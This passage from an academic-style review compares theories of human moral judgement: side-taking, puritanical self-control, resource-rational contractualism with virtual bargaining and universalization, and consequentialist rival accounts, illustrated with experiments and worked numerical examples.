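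DeScioli argues against cooperation theories on the grounds that many animals cooperate without judging one another, and that people condemn harmless or useful things such as birth control and lending at interest. A defender of Baumard and colleagues' theory could reply that people condemn others partly to share information about possible partners and to advertise their own standards. A person's actions and intentions would then matter because they reveal his character. A man who is ready to push somebody off a bridge to save several others might be a worrying partner even if he is right that more people would live. This account explains the interest in intentions better than the coordination theory does, but it has more difficulty explaining punishment, since people could simply avoid a bad partner.

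Deterrence would explain why bystanders punish. On this view, a bystander who punishes a thief is protecting her own property. Krasnow (2016) found that when punishers don't know how someone will treat them, they infer it from how that person treats others, and that this inference predicts whether they punish. When they do know how the person will treat them, they punish based on that instead.

The alliance theory holds that people take sides in moral disputes to build alliances. The victim of a theft needs help only for a while and can return it later, so whoever helps may gain a grateful friend. The theory explains why bystanders get involved, and also why so much of morality concerns harm, because greater harm creates greater need. But it makes impartiality puzzling, since someone who takes sides purely on the basis of conduct could turn against her friends. Defenders of the theory answer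 that people need an impartial view of what everyone has done to predict whom others will support, even if they choose their own side out of loyalty. The participants in *Standing on principle* did more than use impartiality to make predictions, since they excused people who had acted on principle against a friend.

### Wrongs without victims

Many societies forbid harmless foods. Darwin treated such useless rules, including Hindu food taboos, as errors in a system that had evolved for the good of the group. DeScioli and Kurzban think researchers should instead take them as evidence that the system has a different function. A trait can look like a mistake when people misidentify its function, as a penguin's wing does to someone who assumes it is for flying.

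Proponents of this account cite studies in which people judged harmless violations, such as eating one's dog after it had died naturally. How harmful participants thought an act was did not predict how wrong they thought it was. In another study, researchers asked about policies such as a market in human organs, then added provisions to meet participants' objections about welfare. Roughly half of the participants still condemned the policies. Some of them may have doubted that the provisions would work, but it would be surprising if all of them did.

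The side-taking theory can explain useless rules, and even harmful ones. A taboo on pork can unite bystanders as well as a ban on theft, as long as they all accept it. But a man who eats pork alone at home has no opponent, so bystanders have no sides to take. DeScioli could say that the offence becomes useful later, when the man quarrels with somebody about something else. In his theory, bystanders oppose whichever disputant did the more wrongful thing, and accusations of blasphemy can turn a crowd against someone. But if this is why people condemn victimless wrongs, they should care about them mainly when a quarrel is under way or likely. In fact, many people disapprove of the private habits of strangers with whom nobody they know will ever quarrel.

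Fitouchi, André and Baumard (2023), in *The puritanical moral contract*, defend an explanation based on cooperation. Cooperation requires self-control because the temptation to cheat is immediate, while the benefits of a good reputation come later. They argue that people condemn drunkenness, gluttony, lust and immodest dress, even before anyone has been cheated, because they believe these weaken self-control and so lead to violence, adultery or idleness. The theory depends on people holding these beliefs, which could be false.

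Fitouchi and his colleagues cite their own work with Daniel Nettle, which concludes that people moralise harmless bodily pleasures because they think such pleasures reduce self-control and cooperativeness. They also cite research by Moon, Wongsomboon and Sevi, in which beliefs about men's sexual self-control predicted attitudes towards women's immodest clothing and breastfeeding in public. A pure side-taking theory gives no particular reason to expect that connection. But people who already disapprove of immodest clothing may adopt a low opinion of men's self-control to justify their disapproval. DeScioli and Kurzban similarly argue that people often cite harm to defend judgements that it did not produce.

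Commentators on the theory questioned the notion of purity, the role of popular beliefs about self-control in moral judgement, and how the theory handles cultural differences. They also asked the more basic question of how morality relates to cooperation. Fitouchi and colleagues answered the counter-arguments but accepted some corrections and extensions.

Among food rules, the self-control theory explains fasting and the condemnation of gluttony well. It has more trouble with a ban on one kind of meat, because a man who eats a large plate of mutton shows no more restraint than a man who eats the same amount of pork. Fitouchi and colleagues can say that keeping any strict religious rule is good practice in resisting temptation. That may be partly true, but almost any pointless rule would then count as practice, and the theory would constrain the content of moral rules no more than DeScioli's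 does.

The two explanations still differ about what should make people condemn a victimless act more strongly. Suppose the colleague eats one of her own granola bars on a day when her religion requires her to fast, and on another day eats one that contains a forbidden fat. If puritanical rules protect self-control, people should condemn her more for breaking the fast than for eating the fat, and those who think that one lapse leads to another should condemn her most. If condemnation coordinates bystanders, her reasons for eating should matter less than whether people are confident that everyone around them accepts the rule. Researchers could measure both beliefs before telling participants what she ate.

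## Rules and welfare sums as cheap approximations of agreement

People keep to some moral rules even where breaking them would do more good. DeScioli takes this as a sign that the rules do not exist to promote welfare, but they may promote it by sparing people from having to judge each case. A driver gains nothing by waiting at a red light on an empty road at three in the morning, but obeying the lights is still a useful general rule, because judging at every junction whether it is safe to go would take effort and drivers would sometimes get it wrong.

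Levine and colleagues apply this kind of explanation to much of morality. In their theory, resource-rational contractualism, the ideal moral judgement is the one that the affected people would reach if they negotiated over the case. They seldom can, so most judgements come from methods that take less effort and usually give a similar answer. Several psychologists had already described moral rules as shortcuts to the greatest total welfare. Levine and colleagues instead think that rules are shortcuts to an agreement that benefits everyone involved, and that adding up welfare is another shortcut to that agreement.

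They call this a "triple theory", a term from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that philosophers who base morality on agreement, on rules and on consequences are converging on the same theory. Levine and colleagues make a similar claim about the mind, but they treat agreement as the ideal that the other two approximate.

### Two ways to save effort

In a full negotiation, everyone affected meets, shares what they know and agrees on what to do in that case. People can save effort by simulating the negotiation in their heads or by reusing an earlier agreement. Levine and colleagues call the first method model-based and the second model-free, terms they take from research on learning. Planning a route from a map is model-based because it uses a model of the streets, whereas taking the usual turning is model-free.

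People can also save effort by agreeing on more general terms. An agreement about one case doesn't help with the next, so they may instead agree on how much weight to give each person's welfare, or on rules about what people may do. Combining the two ways of saving effort gives nine methods.

| What the agreement covers | Negotiate | Simulate the negotiation | Reuse an earlier agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
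| This case only | Talk it over | Virtual bargaining | Follow precedent |
| Weights on people's welfare | Argue over who should count for how much | Consider how much an act would suggest one cares | Add up welfare using the settled weights |
| Rules for acts | Draw up a rule | Universalization | Follow the rule |

The methods in the first row deal with one case at a time. Two neighbours who both need a shared driveway on Saturday can talk it over. A doctor can't ask an unconscious crash victim for consent, but the law lets her operate because he would presumably give it. This is virtual bargaining, which means imagining what the affected parties would agree to if they could negotiate. Precedent takes even less thought. If a student arrives five minutes late on the first day and the professor says nothing, the student will feel cheated when he loses marks for the same lateness on the second.

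In the second row, people settle how much each person counts. They rarely ask outright to count three-quarters as much as the other person instead of half, but they do quarrel about it. A child who complains that her sister got more juice may care less about the juice than about which of them her parents favour. Levine and colleagues see anger as a way of demanding more weight, and remorse as a way of conceding it. People can also anticipate the quarrel. A guest thinking of leaving a friend's wedding early may worry less about what the friend will miss than about seeming to care too little. Once the weights are settled, people can apply them. Parents who have always counted their children's wishes equally can give one child the corner of the cake and another the piece with the most frosting, without reconsidering whether the children count equally.

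The last row covers rules. Two parents might agree that one of them will collect the children from gymnastics every Wednesday. Someone holding an empty can in a park with no bin might ask what the park would look like if everybody dropped theirs. This is universalization, which means judging an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. A swimmer at an unfamiliar pool doesn't run on the tiles because the last pool had a rule against it.

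### Why the shortcuts usually work

A rule has to be general enough to use again but specific enough to be right most of the time. Levine and colleagues imagine a rule against stealing from a woman in a floral dress at a particular café on 7 May, which would never be wrong but would be useful only once. The rule "Don't do anything!" covers every situation but is wrong in most of them. Useful rules lie between these extremes, so they are bound to be wrong in some cases.

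Choosing the option with the greatest total welfare can leave one person with nothing, but Levine and colleagues argue that the gains tend to spread over many decisions, which makes the policy acceptable to everyone. Suppose two housemates face ten decisions, and in each one of them could gain 3 units of welfare while the other loses 1. If each housemate gets five of these opportunities and they always choose the greater total, both end up 10 better off without negotiating. If all ten opportunities go to the same housemate, she gains 30 and the other loses 10, so he will want a different arrangement. Adding up welfare therefore approximates agreement well only when the opportunities are spread fairly evenly.

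The weights also depend on the occasion. A kindergarten teacher gives his pupils a lot of weight during the school day and his parents little, and over the holidays he does the opposite. This makes sense if the weights come from agreements, because he agreed to look after the children at school and not at Christmas. The change would be hard to explain if he had one fixed set of weights for everybody he knows, as the agents in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulations did.

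### The granola bar by rule and by imagined agreement

Suppose the hungry worker follows a rule against taking things from other people's desks. He only has to know that the granola bar is on someone else's desk to leave it alone.

For virtual bargaining he needs to know more. He imagines asking his absent colleague, and her answer will depend on how many bars she has, how hungry he is and whether he means to replace the one he takes. Her habit of telling people to help themselves is useful evidence, but it depends on why she does it. He can conclude that she would agree now if she doesn't mind losing a bar, but not if she likes to see who is taking them, because she isn't there to see him.

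Researchers first developed virtual bargaining to explain how people coordinate without talking. Suppose two players must each choose A or B. If both choose A, the first gets 10 and the second gets 9. If both choose B, the first gets 1 and the second gets 11. If their choices differ, both get nothing. Once their choices match, neither player can gain by switching alone, so ordinary game theory does not determine which option they will choose. If they imagine negotiating, they can see that the first player would never settle for B, so both choose A.

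However, A also gives the greater total, 19 against 12, so this example does not show that they imagined a negotiation. Levine and colleagues cite other games in which players do not simply choose the greatest total. To test the idea in morality, they needed a case where an agreement, a rule and a sum of welfare would lead to different judgements.

### Painting the neighbour's house

In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) used a deliberately odd story so that participants could not reuse an earlier judgement. A rich stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as paint the house blue. Hank can do it and take the money, or refuse. Normally only the owner may alter a house, but the neighbour might be delighted to have a blue house and half a million dollars.

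The first experiment had 360 online participants in six groups of 60. In five of the groups the stranger offered $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million, and in the sixth he threatened to kill Hank's son. Each participant judged whether it would be morally acceptable for Hank to carry out each of ten requests, ranging from painting the neighbour's mailbox to demolishing his house. They then said how much Hank should give the neighbour if he went ahead. Another 100 participants estimated the least that Hank would accept to let someone do the same things to his own property.

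The researchers compared several accounts of how people might judge Hank.

| Account | Effect of a larger offer | Effect of greater damage | What Hank should give the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | None | None | No prediction |
| Lenient rule | None | Less acceptable | No prediction |
| Greatest total welfare | More acceptable | Less acceptable | Any amount, or half if equal shares do the most good |
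| Hank's own preferences, including some concern for his neighbour | More acceptable | Less acceptable | The cost of the damage, or the whole offer if that is too small |
| Agreement | More acceptable | Less acceptable | The cost of the damage or half the offer, or the whole offer if that is too small |

Larger offers made the requests more acceptable and greater damage made them less so, which counts against both rule-based accounts as explanations of the overall pattern. In a regression on the log odds of approval, the coefficient was 0.136 for the logarithm of the offer and −0.212 for the logarithm of the compensation. The researchers set the compensation high enough to satisfy 90% of the people who had estimated it. They reasoned that Hank has to be confident his neighbour would agree, and although most people wouldn't mind a blue mailbox, the neighbour's grandfather might have made this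 one.

The two coefficients suggest that something besides an imagined agreement influenced participants. If approval depended only on whether the offer could cover the damage, multiplying both the offer and the damage by ten should not change it, but with these coefficients approval would fall. Participants may have counted the damage itself against Hank, as the lenient rule predicts, although the difference between the coefficients could also come from the indirect way of measuring compensation.

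Most participants (59.7%) also showed no sign of bargaining, judging every request they saw unacceptable. Approval rarely rose above 50% except when Hank's son was in danger. Levine and colleagues claim only that people sometimes use virtual bargaining. They add that a culture must also accept it as a way of deciding, so people elsewhere might use it more or less often.

Unlike its closest rivals, the agreement account predicts that some people will set the payment at the cost of the damage and others at an even split. But a mix of participants, some who cared somewhat about the neighbour and some who wanted the greatest total, would produce the same pattern. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025), which reviews the later experiments, reports that participants thought it best to pay the neighbour rather than a charity or someone else whose property had suffered similar damage.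 General concern for others would not favour the neighbour, but a simple rule that people should pay for what they damage would, so this result does not establish that anyone imagined a negotiation.

Another later result is harder to explain with such a rule. People were more willing to let Hank go ahead if the story described the neighbour as reasonable and likely to agree, and less willing if it described him as unreasonable, even though repainting the house would cost the same in either case.

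Le Pargneux and his colleagues also ran a version with real prizes. A player could destroy another player's lottery ticket without permission, which released extra tickets. Most participants thought it morally better to destroy the ticket and split the extra ones with its owner than to leave the ticket alone, keep all the extra tickets, or give a third player extra tickets that were worth more. The last option would have produced the greatest total, so the result is good evidence that they weren't simply adding up welfare.

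In a second game, two players could earn unequal rewards by coordinating, without talking, on which of them would press a button. They could use the roll of a coloured die to decide. Third parties judged the same action more harshly when it went against the die roll than when the die gave no guidance. The players had never agreed to follow the die, so people seem to hold others to agreements they could easily have made.

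### What if everybody did that?

Virtual bargaining becomes impractical when an act affects a whole town. Levine and colleagues propose that people then use universalization to consider which rule the town would accept.

In the main experiments, which Le Pargneux reviews, a man considers fishing in a lake with a new and more effective hook. If enough people start using it, the fish population will collapse. For example, if the lake can support five such hooks but not six, and only two people want one, no harm will come even if both use it. If twenty people want one, they would ruin the lake together. There is no rule about the new hook, and the man's own use of it has the same harmless effect in both cases. Universalization should nevertheless lead people to approve in the first case and disapprove in the second.

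Participants' judgements depended on how many people were interested in using the hook, whether there was a threshold, and how everyone would fare if they all used it. Competing models based on rules, outcomes or existing norms could not explain all three effects. The number of interested people also affected the judgements of children aged 4 to 11. These results are harder to interpret if participants expected the other nineteen to copy the man, because they would then have an ordinary reason to object to the likely consequences. The story therefore has to make clear that nobody will copy him.

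Awad and colleagues, whose work Le Pargneux also describes, asked people about jumping the queue at a deli, an airport or a single-occupancy bathroom. Participants rated various consequences, and their rating of what would happen if people could always jump the queue for the same reason correlated most strongly with whether they found the act unacceptable. This is weaker evidence than the fishing experiments, because people who already disapprove of queue-jumping may be inclined to say its consequences would be terrible.

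Universalization and virtual bargaining can imply different judgements about taking the granola bar. The colleague might gladly let one hungry worker have a bar, but if everyone in the office felt free to take one, she would soon stop bringing them. If the fishing results apply here, people should object more to his taking a bar when many of his co-workers are also hungry, even if none of them takes one.

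Levine and colleagues also expect people to use universalization to choose rules, not just to judge single acts. They had no evidence for this yet and suggested it for future research.

### When is it worth thinking harder?

People need some way to choose among so many methods. By the standard of resource rationality, they should put in more effort when it prevents sufficiently serious mistakes. The table uses invented numbers to show how this might work for the worker and his colleague. The stakes are how bad a wrong answer would be, and the total is the effort plus the product of the stakes and the chance of error.

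| Method | Effort | Chance of error | Total if stakes are 2 | Total if stakes are 100 | Total if stakes are 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 0 | 20% | **0.4** | 20 | 80 |
| Imagine her answer | 1 | 5% | 1.1 | **6** | 21 |
| Phone her | 10 | 0% | 10 | 10 | **10** |

If the worker is only a little hungry, he should follow the rule and leave the bar alone. If he is about to faint, he should imagine her answer. If he wants to borrow her car for a week, he should phone her. With these numbers, imagining her answer becomes better than following the rule once the stakes exceed about 6.7.

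*Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a probabilistic model of this choice for the house-painting task. In the model, people follow a rule when little is at stake and use virtual bargaining when more is. The researchers varied the stakes and fitted the model to participants' judgements. According to Le Pargneux, about a third of participants switched between the two methods, another third always bargained, and the rest always followed the rule. The part of the model that weighs effort against accuracy helped to explain the data in comparisons with other models.

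Only the participants who switched showed the behaviour that distinguishes this theory from others. Levine and colleagues could say that the others found virtual bargaining so easy, or so hard, that the stakes never made a difference. Researchers could test that explanation by changing how much effort thinking takes, for example by making participants remember a long number while they judge. If that doubled the effort of imagining an answer, the point at which people switch in the example above should rise from about 6.7 to about 13.3.

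The stakes are also easy to confuse with the terms of the bargain. A larger offer gives Hank more reason to think carefully, but it also makes his neighbour more likely to agree. To change only the stakes, researchers have to raise the offer and the damage together.

In *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, Kardos doubts that the methods form such a neat hierarchy. He argues that computational capacity alone does not determine which one people use, and points out that judgements made without simulation are persistent and influential. If he is right, many people will keep following a rule even when they have plenty of time to think and the stakes are high.

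The trolley cases from earlier research seem to support him. Five lives are at stake, yet most people still refuse to let someone throw a man off a bridge to save them. They may have thought it through and realised that the man would never agree, but that wouldn't explain why most people allow the train to hit the man on the side track, who wouldn't agree either. An agreement made beforehand, when none of the six men knows which position he will be in, doesn't explain the difference either. Each man would have five chances in six of surviving if the one is sacrificed, and one in six otherwise, so they should all agree to the sacrifice in both cases. Levine and colleagues can attribute the difference to a rule against attacking people, which works very well in everyday life, but they would still have to explain why people rely on it in a situation this strange and serious.

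Levine and colleagues allow that self-interest, as well as accuracy and effort, can influence which method a person uses. Suppose two coworkers want the same vacant office, and by custom it goes to whoever has worked there longer. The newer coworker may call for a fresh discussion because she expects to do better in it, not because the custom is a poor guide to what everyone would accept. This is realistic, but it means that people may choose a method that serves them and makes the resulting judgement a worse approximation of agreement.

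### How rules get made, broken and revised

A list of moral rules does not explain where new rules come from. In Levine and colleagues' account, people negotiate some rules openly, as fishermen do when they set limits on a shared fishery. They arrive at others by imagining what everyone would accept, or by extending a rule from a similar situation. Newcomers can then learn a rule by watching others, without knowing about the bargain behind it.

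The same process should explain how people revise rules. Early in the COVID pandemic, many people adopted broad rules, such as isolating completely or wearing a mask at all times. They later added exceptions for small groups of friends, for people outdoors who kept their distance, and for a sip of water on a plane. Levine and colleagues think that when circumstances change suddenly, people typically start with a crude rule and refine it as they find cases where nobody benefits from keeping it. People should put more effort into refining a rule when the situation is unusual or the stakes are high.

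People do not allow an exception to a rule every time it would do some good. A customer who was given the wrong coffee can usually go straight back to the counter, but a customer in a hurry can't, even if both would save the same amount of time. Levine and colleagues explain this by the function of a queue, which is to share out the waiting fairly. The first customer has already waited, while the second wants to avoid waiting. This explanation fits Flanagan and colleagues' finding that people's opinion of a rule affects how they apply it.

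People have to work out a rule's function before they can use it in this way. Levine and colleagues suggest that they reason backwards from the rule to the agreement that would have produced it. For example, a visitor to a village might learn that people can take as much water as they like from a nearby well, but only one bucket a week from a distant one, unless they are pregnant or ill. The visitor can guess that the distant water is scarce and better, and perhaps cleaner. A girl who is allowed to slurp her soup in front of her disgusted sister but not her calm grandmother can infer that her grandmother secretly hates the noise, and that her grandmother's wishes count for more than her sister's.

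This is a plausible account of how people find exceptions, but reasoning this way could mislead them about rules that one side imposed. Suppose a company forbids its staff to discuss their pay. A new employee who assumes that everyone agreed to the rule might decide that it protects people's privacy, when it may only help the company pay some staff less. If people reason as Levine and colleagues suggest, they should tend to see a shared benefit even in rules that have none. Researchers could test this with invented rules whose origins they control.

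### Does anyone imagine the negotiation?

A person can judge a case as if the people involved had bargained, without imagining the bargain. Le Pargneux distinguishes "fully-fledged" virtual bargaining, in which a person pictures the offers and counter-offers, from a "minimal" kind, in which the person goes straight to a result that both sides would accept, such as an even split. Two people carrying a couch through a doorway use the minimal kind, with hardly any conscious thought. He concludes that the experiments support minimal virtual bargaining but leave it unclear how much people use the full version.

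The minimal kind is hard to distinguish from a rule. A participant who tells Hank to give his neighbour half the money may have worked out what the neighbour would accept, or may just believe that people should split a windfall. Levine and colleagues would count both as approximations of agreement. That makes their theory broader, but researchers cannot tell from these judgements which method a participant used. They could test this by telling participants a fact that affects the negotiation but not the usual rule, such as that the neighbour urgently needs money and would accept very little. People who simulate the negotiation should then lower the payment, while people who apply the rule should still say half.

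Evidence from children has the same difficulty. Levine and colleagues predict that moral judgement will change as children learn to reason about bargaining. They note that young children accept a small harm to someone if it prevents a greater harm to the same person, perhaps because that person would agree. But a child who only added up harms would also accept it, because the person ends up better off. Experiments on explicit agreements give clearer evidence. In one that Le Pargneux describes, children aged three and five agreed to play a game with a puppet, which then left. They protested least when the puppet had asked for permission to leave and they had given it. These children understood that people can release each other from an agreement, but the experiment does not show that they could imagine an agreement nobody had made.

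The theory also does not specify the format in which the mind stores an agreement. When the colleague says "help yourselves", the worker might remember a list of occasions when people took a bar, a general permission with some exceptions, or a principle that he may take one whenever he is fairly sure that she wouldn't mind. These would lead to the same behaviour on most days, but they make different demands on memory and reasoning. A list, for example, becomes harder to use as it grows. Until theorists settle on a format, they can't calculate which method takes the least mental effort, and resource rationality will remain more of a guiding idea than a source of exact predictions. A format that allows for degrees of confidence seems the most promising, since few agreements cover every situation in advance, and participants in the house-painting study seemed to care how likely the neighbour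 was to agree.

Levine and colleagues' article drew 27 commentaries. In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, they group their replies into possible extensions, challenges and wider applications. A question about mental format fits best among the extensions, because any answer would make the theory more precise. Kardos's objection is more of a challenge, since it concerns whether people choose their methods for the reasons the theory gives.

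### Cheap rules or robust ones?

Even if moral rules serve agreement, people may keep them rigid for a reason other than saving mental effort. A rigid rule can work better than a flexible one when people are mistaken, biased or dishonest. Suppose the office replaces its rule against taking food with permission to take it whenever the owner would agree. Hungry people will tend to overestimate how generous their colleagues are, and anyone caught can claim they were sure the owner wouldn't mind. A rule that everyone must ask first leaves much less room for such excuses.

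Levine and colleagues recognise part of this. They note that it is usually easier to see whether someone has followed a rule than how much weight he gave to other people's welfare, so rules make it easier to know whom to trust or blame. But they treat this as an extra benefit of rules that already save effort, and a robust rule may instead take more effort to follow. To ask first, the worker has to find the colleague or wait until she gets back, when he could have guessed her answer in a second.

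The two explanations also make different predictions about what will make people relax a rule. Suppose the worker knows his colleague would say yes because she told him so that morning, but nobody else heard her. He doesn't have to work out her answer and can't get it wrong, so if rules are rigid to save effort, people who know about the conversation should let him take the bar. If rules are rigid to guard against excuses, some of those people should still want him to ask, and they should stop objecting once she has put her permission in writing.

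## Agreement or welfare as the goal that judgements approximate

Levine and colleagues think that people who follow a rule to save effort are saving themselves the effort of negotiating. Lieder, Cheung and Maier (2026) point out in *What is Morality for?* that theorists can add the same limits on time and effort to goals other than agreement. A mind that aimed to maximise total welfare, but had little time to calculate it, would also rely on rules, precedents and habits. Evidence that moral rules are shortcuts therefore does not yet show that they are shortcuts to agreement.

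They name two other possible goals. One is global consequentialism, the view that acts, rules, motives and ways of deciding should all be judged by their consequences. The other is maximising expected choiceworthiness, which means weighing moral theories by one's confidence in them.

### Two rival goals

An act consequentialist holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences. A global consequentialist applies the same test separately to everything else that can have consequences, and the answers can differ. If the granola bar would do the hungry worker more good than it would do his absent colleague, taking it may be the best act. But the best rule for the office may still be to leave other people's food alone, because hungry people exaggerate how hungry they are. The best character for the worker to have may be one that makes him uneasy about opening her desk. If his co-workers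 find out, it may be best for them to say nothing, since blaming him also has consequences.

As a theory of moral psychology, this view implies that people should have whichever rules, feelings and habits of thought do the most good, given their limited time and information. It applies to guilt and character as well as to acts. Lieder and colleagues suggest that studying other goals, combinations of goals and further mental mechanisms in this way might explain many more features of ordinary morality.

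Expected choiceworthiness is a standard for somebody who isn't sure which moral theory is true. Each option gets a score under each theory. For each option, the person multiplies each score by his confidence in that theory and adds up the results. Suppose the worker is 60% confident that he should maximise welfare and 40% confident that he should respect ownership whatever the consequences. Leaving the bar scores 0 under both theories, and taking it scores as follows:

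| Theory | Confidence | Taking the bar when hungry | Taking the bar when about to faint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise welfare | 60% | 6 − 4 = 2 | 100 − 4 = 96 |
| Respect ownership | 40% | −12 | −12 |
| **Expected choiceworthiness** | | **−3.6** | **52.8** |

He should leave the bar if he is only hungry, even though he thinks the theory that favours taking it is more likely to be true, but he should take it if he is about to faint. To an observer, he seems to follow a rule against taking people's food, with an exception for emergencies. Levine and colleagues explain this same pattern in terms of agreement.

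The result in this example depends heavily on the −12. Neither theory determines how many units of welfare a violation of ownership is worth, and if the figure were −2, taking the bar would score 0.4 and the hungry worker should take it. A more basic problem is that the calculation requires the worker to already have moral theories to be unsure about. Expected choiceworthiness may describe how people combine their moral considerations, but it does not explain why they have them. Global consequentialism offers an explanation, so it is the more direct rival to agreement.

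### Rules as stored welfare sums

The idea that moral rules substitute for calculating total welfare predates resource-rational contractualism. In the 1990s, the psychologist Jonathan Baron argued that people apply rules that usually lead to good consequences even in cases where they don't. Joshua Greene, who explained people's judgements about trolley cases by emotion, also came to treat rules as easier substitutes for working out what does the most good. In 2013, Fiery Cushman used research on learning to explain how such substitutes might form.

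Cushman's model has two systems. One predicts the outcomes of each available act and picks the act with the best outcome. The other attaches a value directly to the act, and adjusts that value whenever the result is better or worse than expected. Suppose a child grabs other children's toys. A toy is worth 2 to her, but the crying and scolding that follow are worth −10, so each grab brings her −8. If she moves her estimate halfway towards the result each time, the value she attaches to grabbing goes from 0 to −4, then −6, then −7. Later she finds a toy that its owner has outgrown. Taking it would do only good, but she still attaches −7 to taking other people's toys. The stored value does not include the reasons that produced it, so it stays the same when those reasons are absent.

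Cushman cites an experiment in which participants performed pretend harmful acts, such as firing a fake gun at someone or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. Their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else do the same things or made similar movements that did not look harmful. In other research, people who said they would be upset to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to reject sacrificing one person to save several, even when they answered the two questions two years apart. How upset they would be to see a football player break his leg predicted their judgements weakly or not at all.

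These results are good evidence that people attach value to acts as such, but they don't show what people learned those values from. The child in the example learns partly from other people's anger, which Levine and colleagues interpret as a demand to count for more. Her −7 could therefore record what other people will put up with or, if the crying itself distressed her, harm. The same learning mechanism can serve either goal, agreement or welfare, and resource-rational contractualism, which Cushman co-authored, takes its "model-free" methods from the same research on learning.

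### Why a consequentialist would keep a promise

The philosopher W. D. Ross raised a difficulty for consequentialists in 1930. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good for him, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, with all other consequences equal. Act consequentialism implies that one should break the promise. Ross thought that only a much larger difference could justify breaking it, and most people probably agree.

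Agrawal and Danks, in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, answer by separating a criterion of rightness, which settles which acts are right, from a decision procedure, which people use to choose. A consequentialist can hold that the right act is always the one with the best consequences and still deny that people should try to calculate them. In the standard theory of rational choice, a person multiplies the value of every possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the results and picks the act with the highest total. Nobody can do this for most decisions. A person with limited time should instead choose the method for which

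expected value of the act it selects − cost of using the method

is greatest. A rule that sometimes selects a worse act can still come out ahead.

Agrawal and Danks illustrate this with guessing. If B happens 90% of the time and A the other 10%, somebody who always guesses B will be right 90% of the time. People often guess B only nine times in ten, which makes them right 82% of the time. This seemingly irrational habit may spare them the work of calculating the exact probabilities, since they can imagine one likely case and go with it. Avoiding that work may be worth the loss of eight percentage points in accuracy.

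Errors in estimating consequences give a consequentialist a further reason to follow rules. Suppose a woman has found that breaking a promise usually does 100 units of net harm, give or take 50. She now estimates that breaking one promise would do 1 unit of good, but her estimates are also typically out by about 50. If her experience and her estimate are equally reliable, her best guess lies halfway between −100 and 1, at −49.5, and she should keep the promise. She should break it only if she estimates a gain of more than 100 units. The numbers are invented, but the example reproduces Ross's intuition using only consequences and uncertainty. It doesn't completely answer Ross, who stipulated that the gain really was 1 unit. A consequentialist has to say that breaking the promise would then be right, and that our reluctance comes from a habit of distrusting such claims.

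Critics have long said that consequentialists who adopt rules must either follow them even when they can see that doing so causes harm, which is rule worship, or add so many exceptions that the rules collapse into case-by-case calculation. Agrawal and Danks compare moral rules to principles of chess. A good player tries to control the centre of the board, but gives it up when she sees a forced checkmate in three moves. She avoids rule worship because her goal is still to win, and her principles don't collapse into calculation because she can't work out every line of play.

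An uneven comparison weakens one of Levine and colleagues' main arguments for agreement. They say that if people aimed at the greatest welfare, they would break promises whenever somebody else's gain outweighed the loss, and would often take property from one person to give it to another. Since people respect promises and property much more strictly than that, agreement seems to fit better. But this argument allows shortcuts only to people who aim at agreement. With the same limits on time and knowledge, people who aim at welfare would also usually keep promises and leave other people's property alone. Lloyd argues more generally, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, that Levine and colleagues overstate the range of moral judgements that rival theories can't easily explain.

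Levine and colleagues also object that the welfare view has no natural place for agreement, but a welfare theorist could quite easily treat agreement as a shortcut to welfare. The colleague knows better than the worker how much she would miss a granola bar, so asking her is a quick way to find out whether taking it would do more harm than good. Levine and colleagues' theory reverses this relationship and treats adding up welfare as a shortcut to agreement.

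Levine and colleagues' remaining argument rests on models of rational choice and evolution, not on how well the theory fits people's judgements. Models of rational choice predict that people with different interests will settle on bargains rather than maximise total welfare. Evolutionary models of partner choice support the same conclusion, since natural selection should not favour people who ruin themselves to benefit a large group. A global consequentialist has to explain how people came to aim at everyone's welfare. Reasoning and culture may have produced that aim, but someone still has to show that they did. This argument is the better reason to prefer agreement, although it supports agreement more as the source of moral judgement than as the standard people now apply.

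### Three drawers

Researchers observe only people's judgements, which depend on both the goal and the effort needed to pursue it. A theorist can often get the same judgements from a different goal by changing the assumed effort. The table shows this for three drawers, each containing one granola bar. The owner's loss includes her annoyance. In the welfare columns, the worker leaves the bar alone out of habit unless the net good he could do outweighs the effort of working it out. He can tell roughly how much is at stake without doing the full calculation.

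| Worker gains | Owner loses | Would she agree? | Agreement, thinking is free | Welfare, thinking costs 5 | Welfare, thinking costs 30 | Welfare, thinking is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | No | Leave | Leave | Leave | Take |
| 30 | 4 | No | Leave | Take | Leave | Take |
| 100 | 4 | Yes | Take | Take | Take | Take |

Agreement and welfare with a thinking cost of 5 give the same answers for the drawers in the top and bottom rows. They differ on the middle drawer, where the worker would gain a lot but the owner would refuse. Even there, either theory can be adjusted to fit what people say. If people say he should leave the bar, a welfare theorist can raise the thinking cost to 30, and the two theories match again. If people say he may take it, an agreement theorist can suggest that they may have found it too much trouble to imagine the owner's answer and added up the gains instead.

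Theorists can also blur the difference by changing what counts as a consequence. Agrawal and Danks mention that philosophers can "consequentialize" a rival theory by ranking outcomes in whatever way reproduces its verdicts. If breaking an agreement counts as a bad enough outcome in itself, a consequentialist will forbid everything that an agreement theorist forbids. Agrawal and Danks use act consequentialism only to illustrate their approach, and say that almost any other criterion of rightness could replace it. Their analysis explains why people, with their limited minds, need rules, whatever goal the rules serve.

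To compare the theories, researchers have to measure in advance how much time and effort thinking takes, and they need cases in which the goals would lead to different judgements.

### Bakers, friends and the price of thinking

Levine and colleagues describe a rich baker and a poor customer. Suppose a loaf is worth 10 to the customer and 1 to the baker, and each coin is worth 3 to the customer and 1 to the baker. Giving the loaf away raises total welfare by 9, and every coin the baker adds raises it by another 2, so he maximises total welfare by giving away both bread and money. In a bargain, the customer would pay. The product of their gains is greatest at a price of two coins, which leaves the customer 4 better off and the baker 1 better off, a total gain of only 5.

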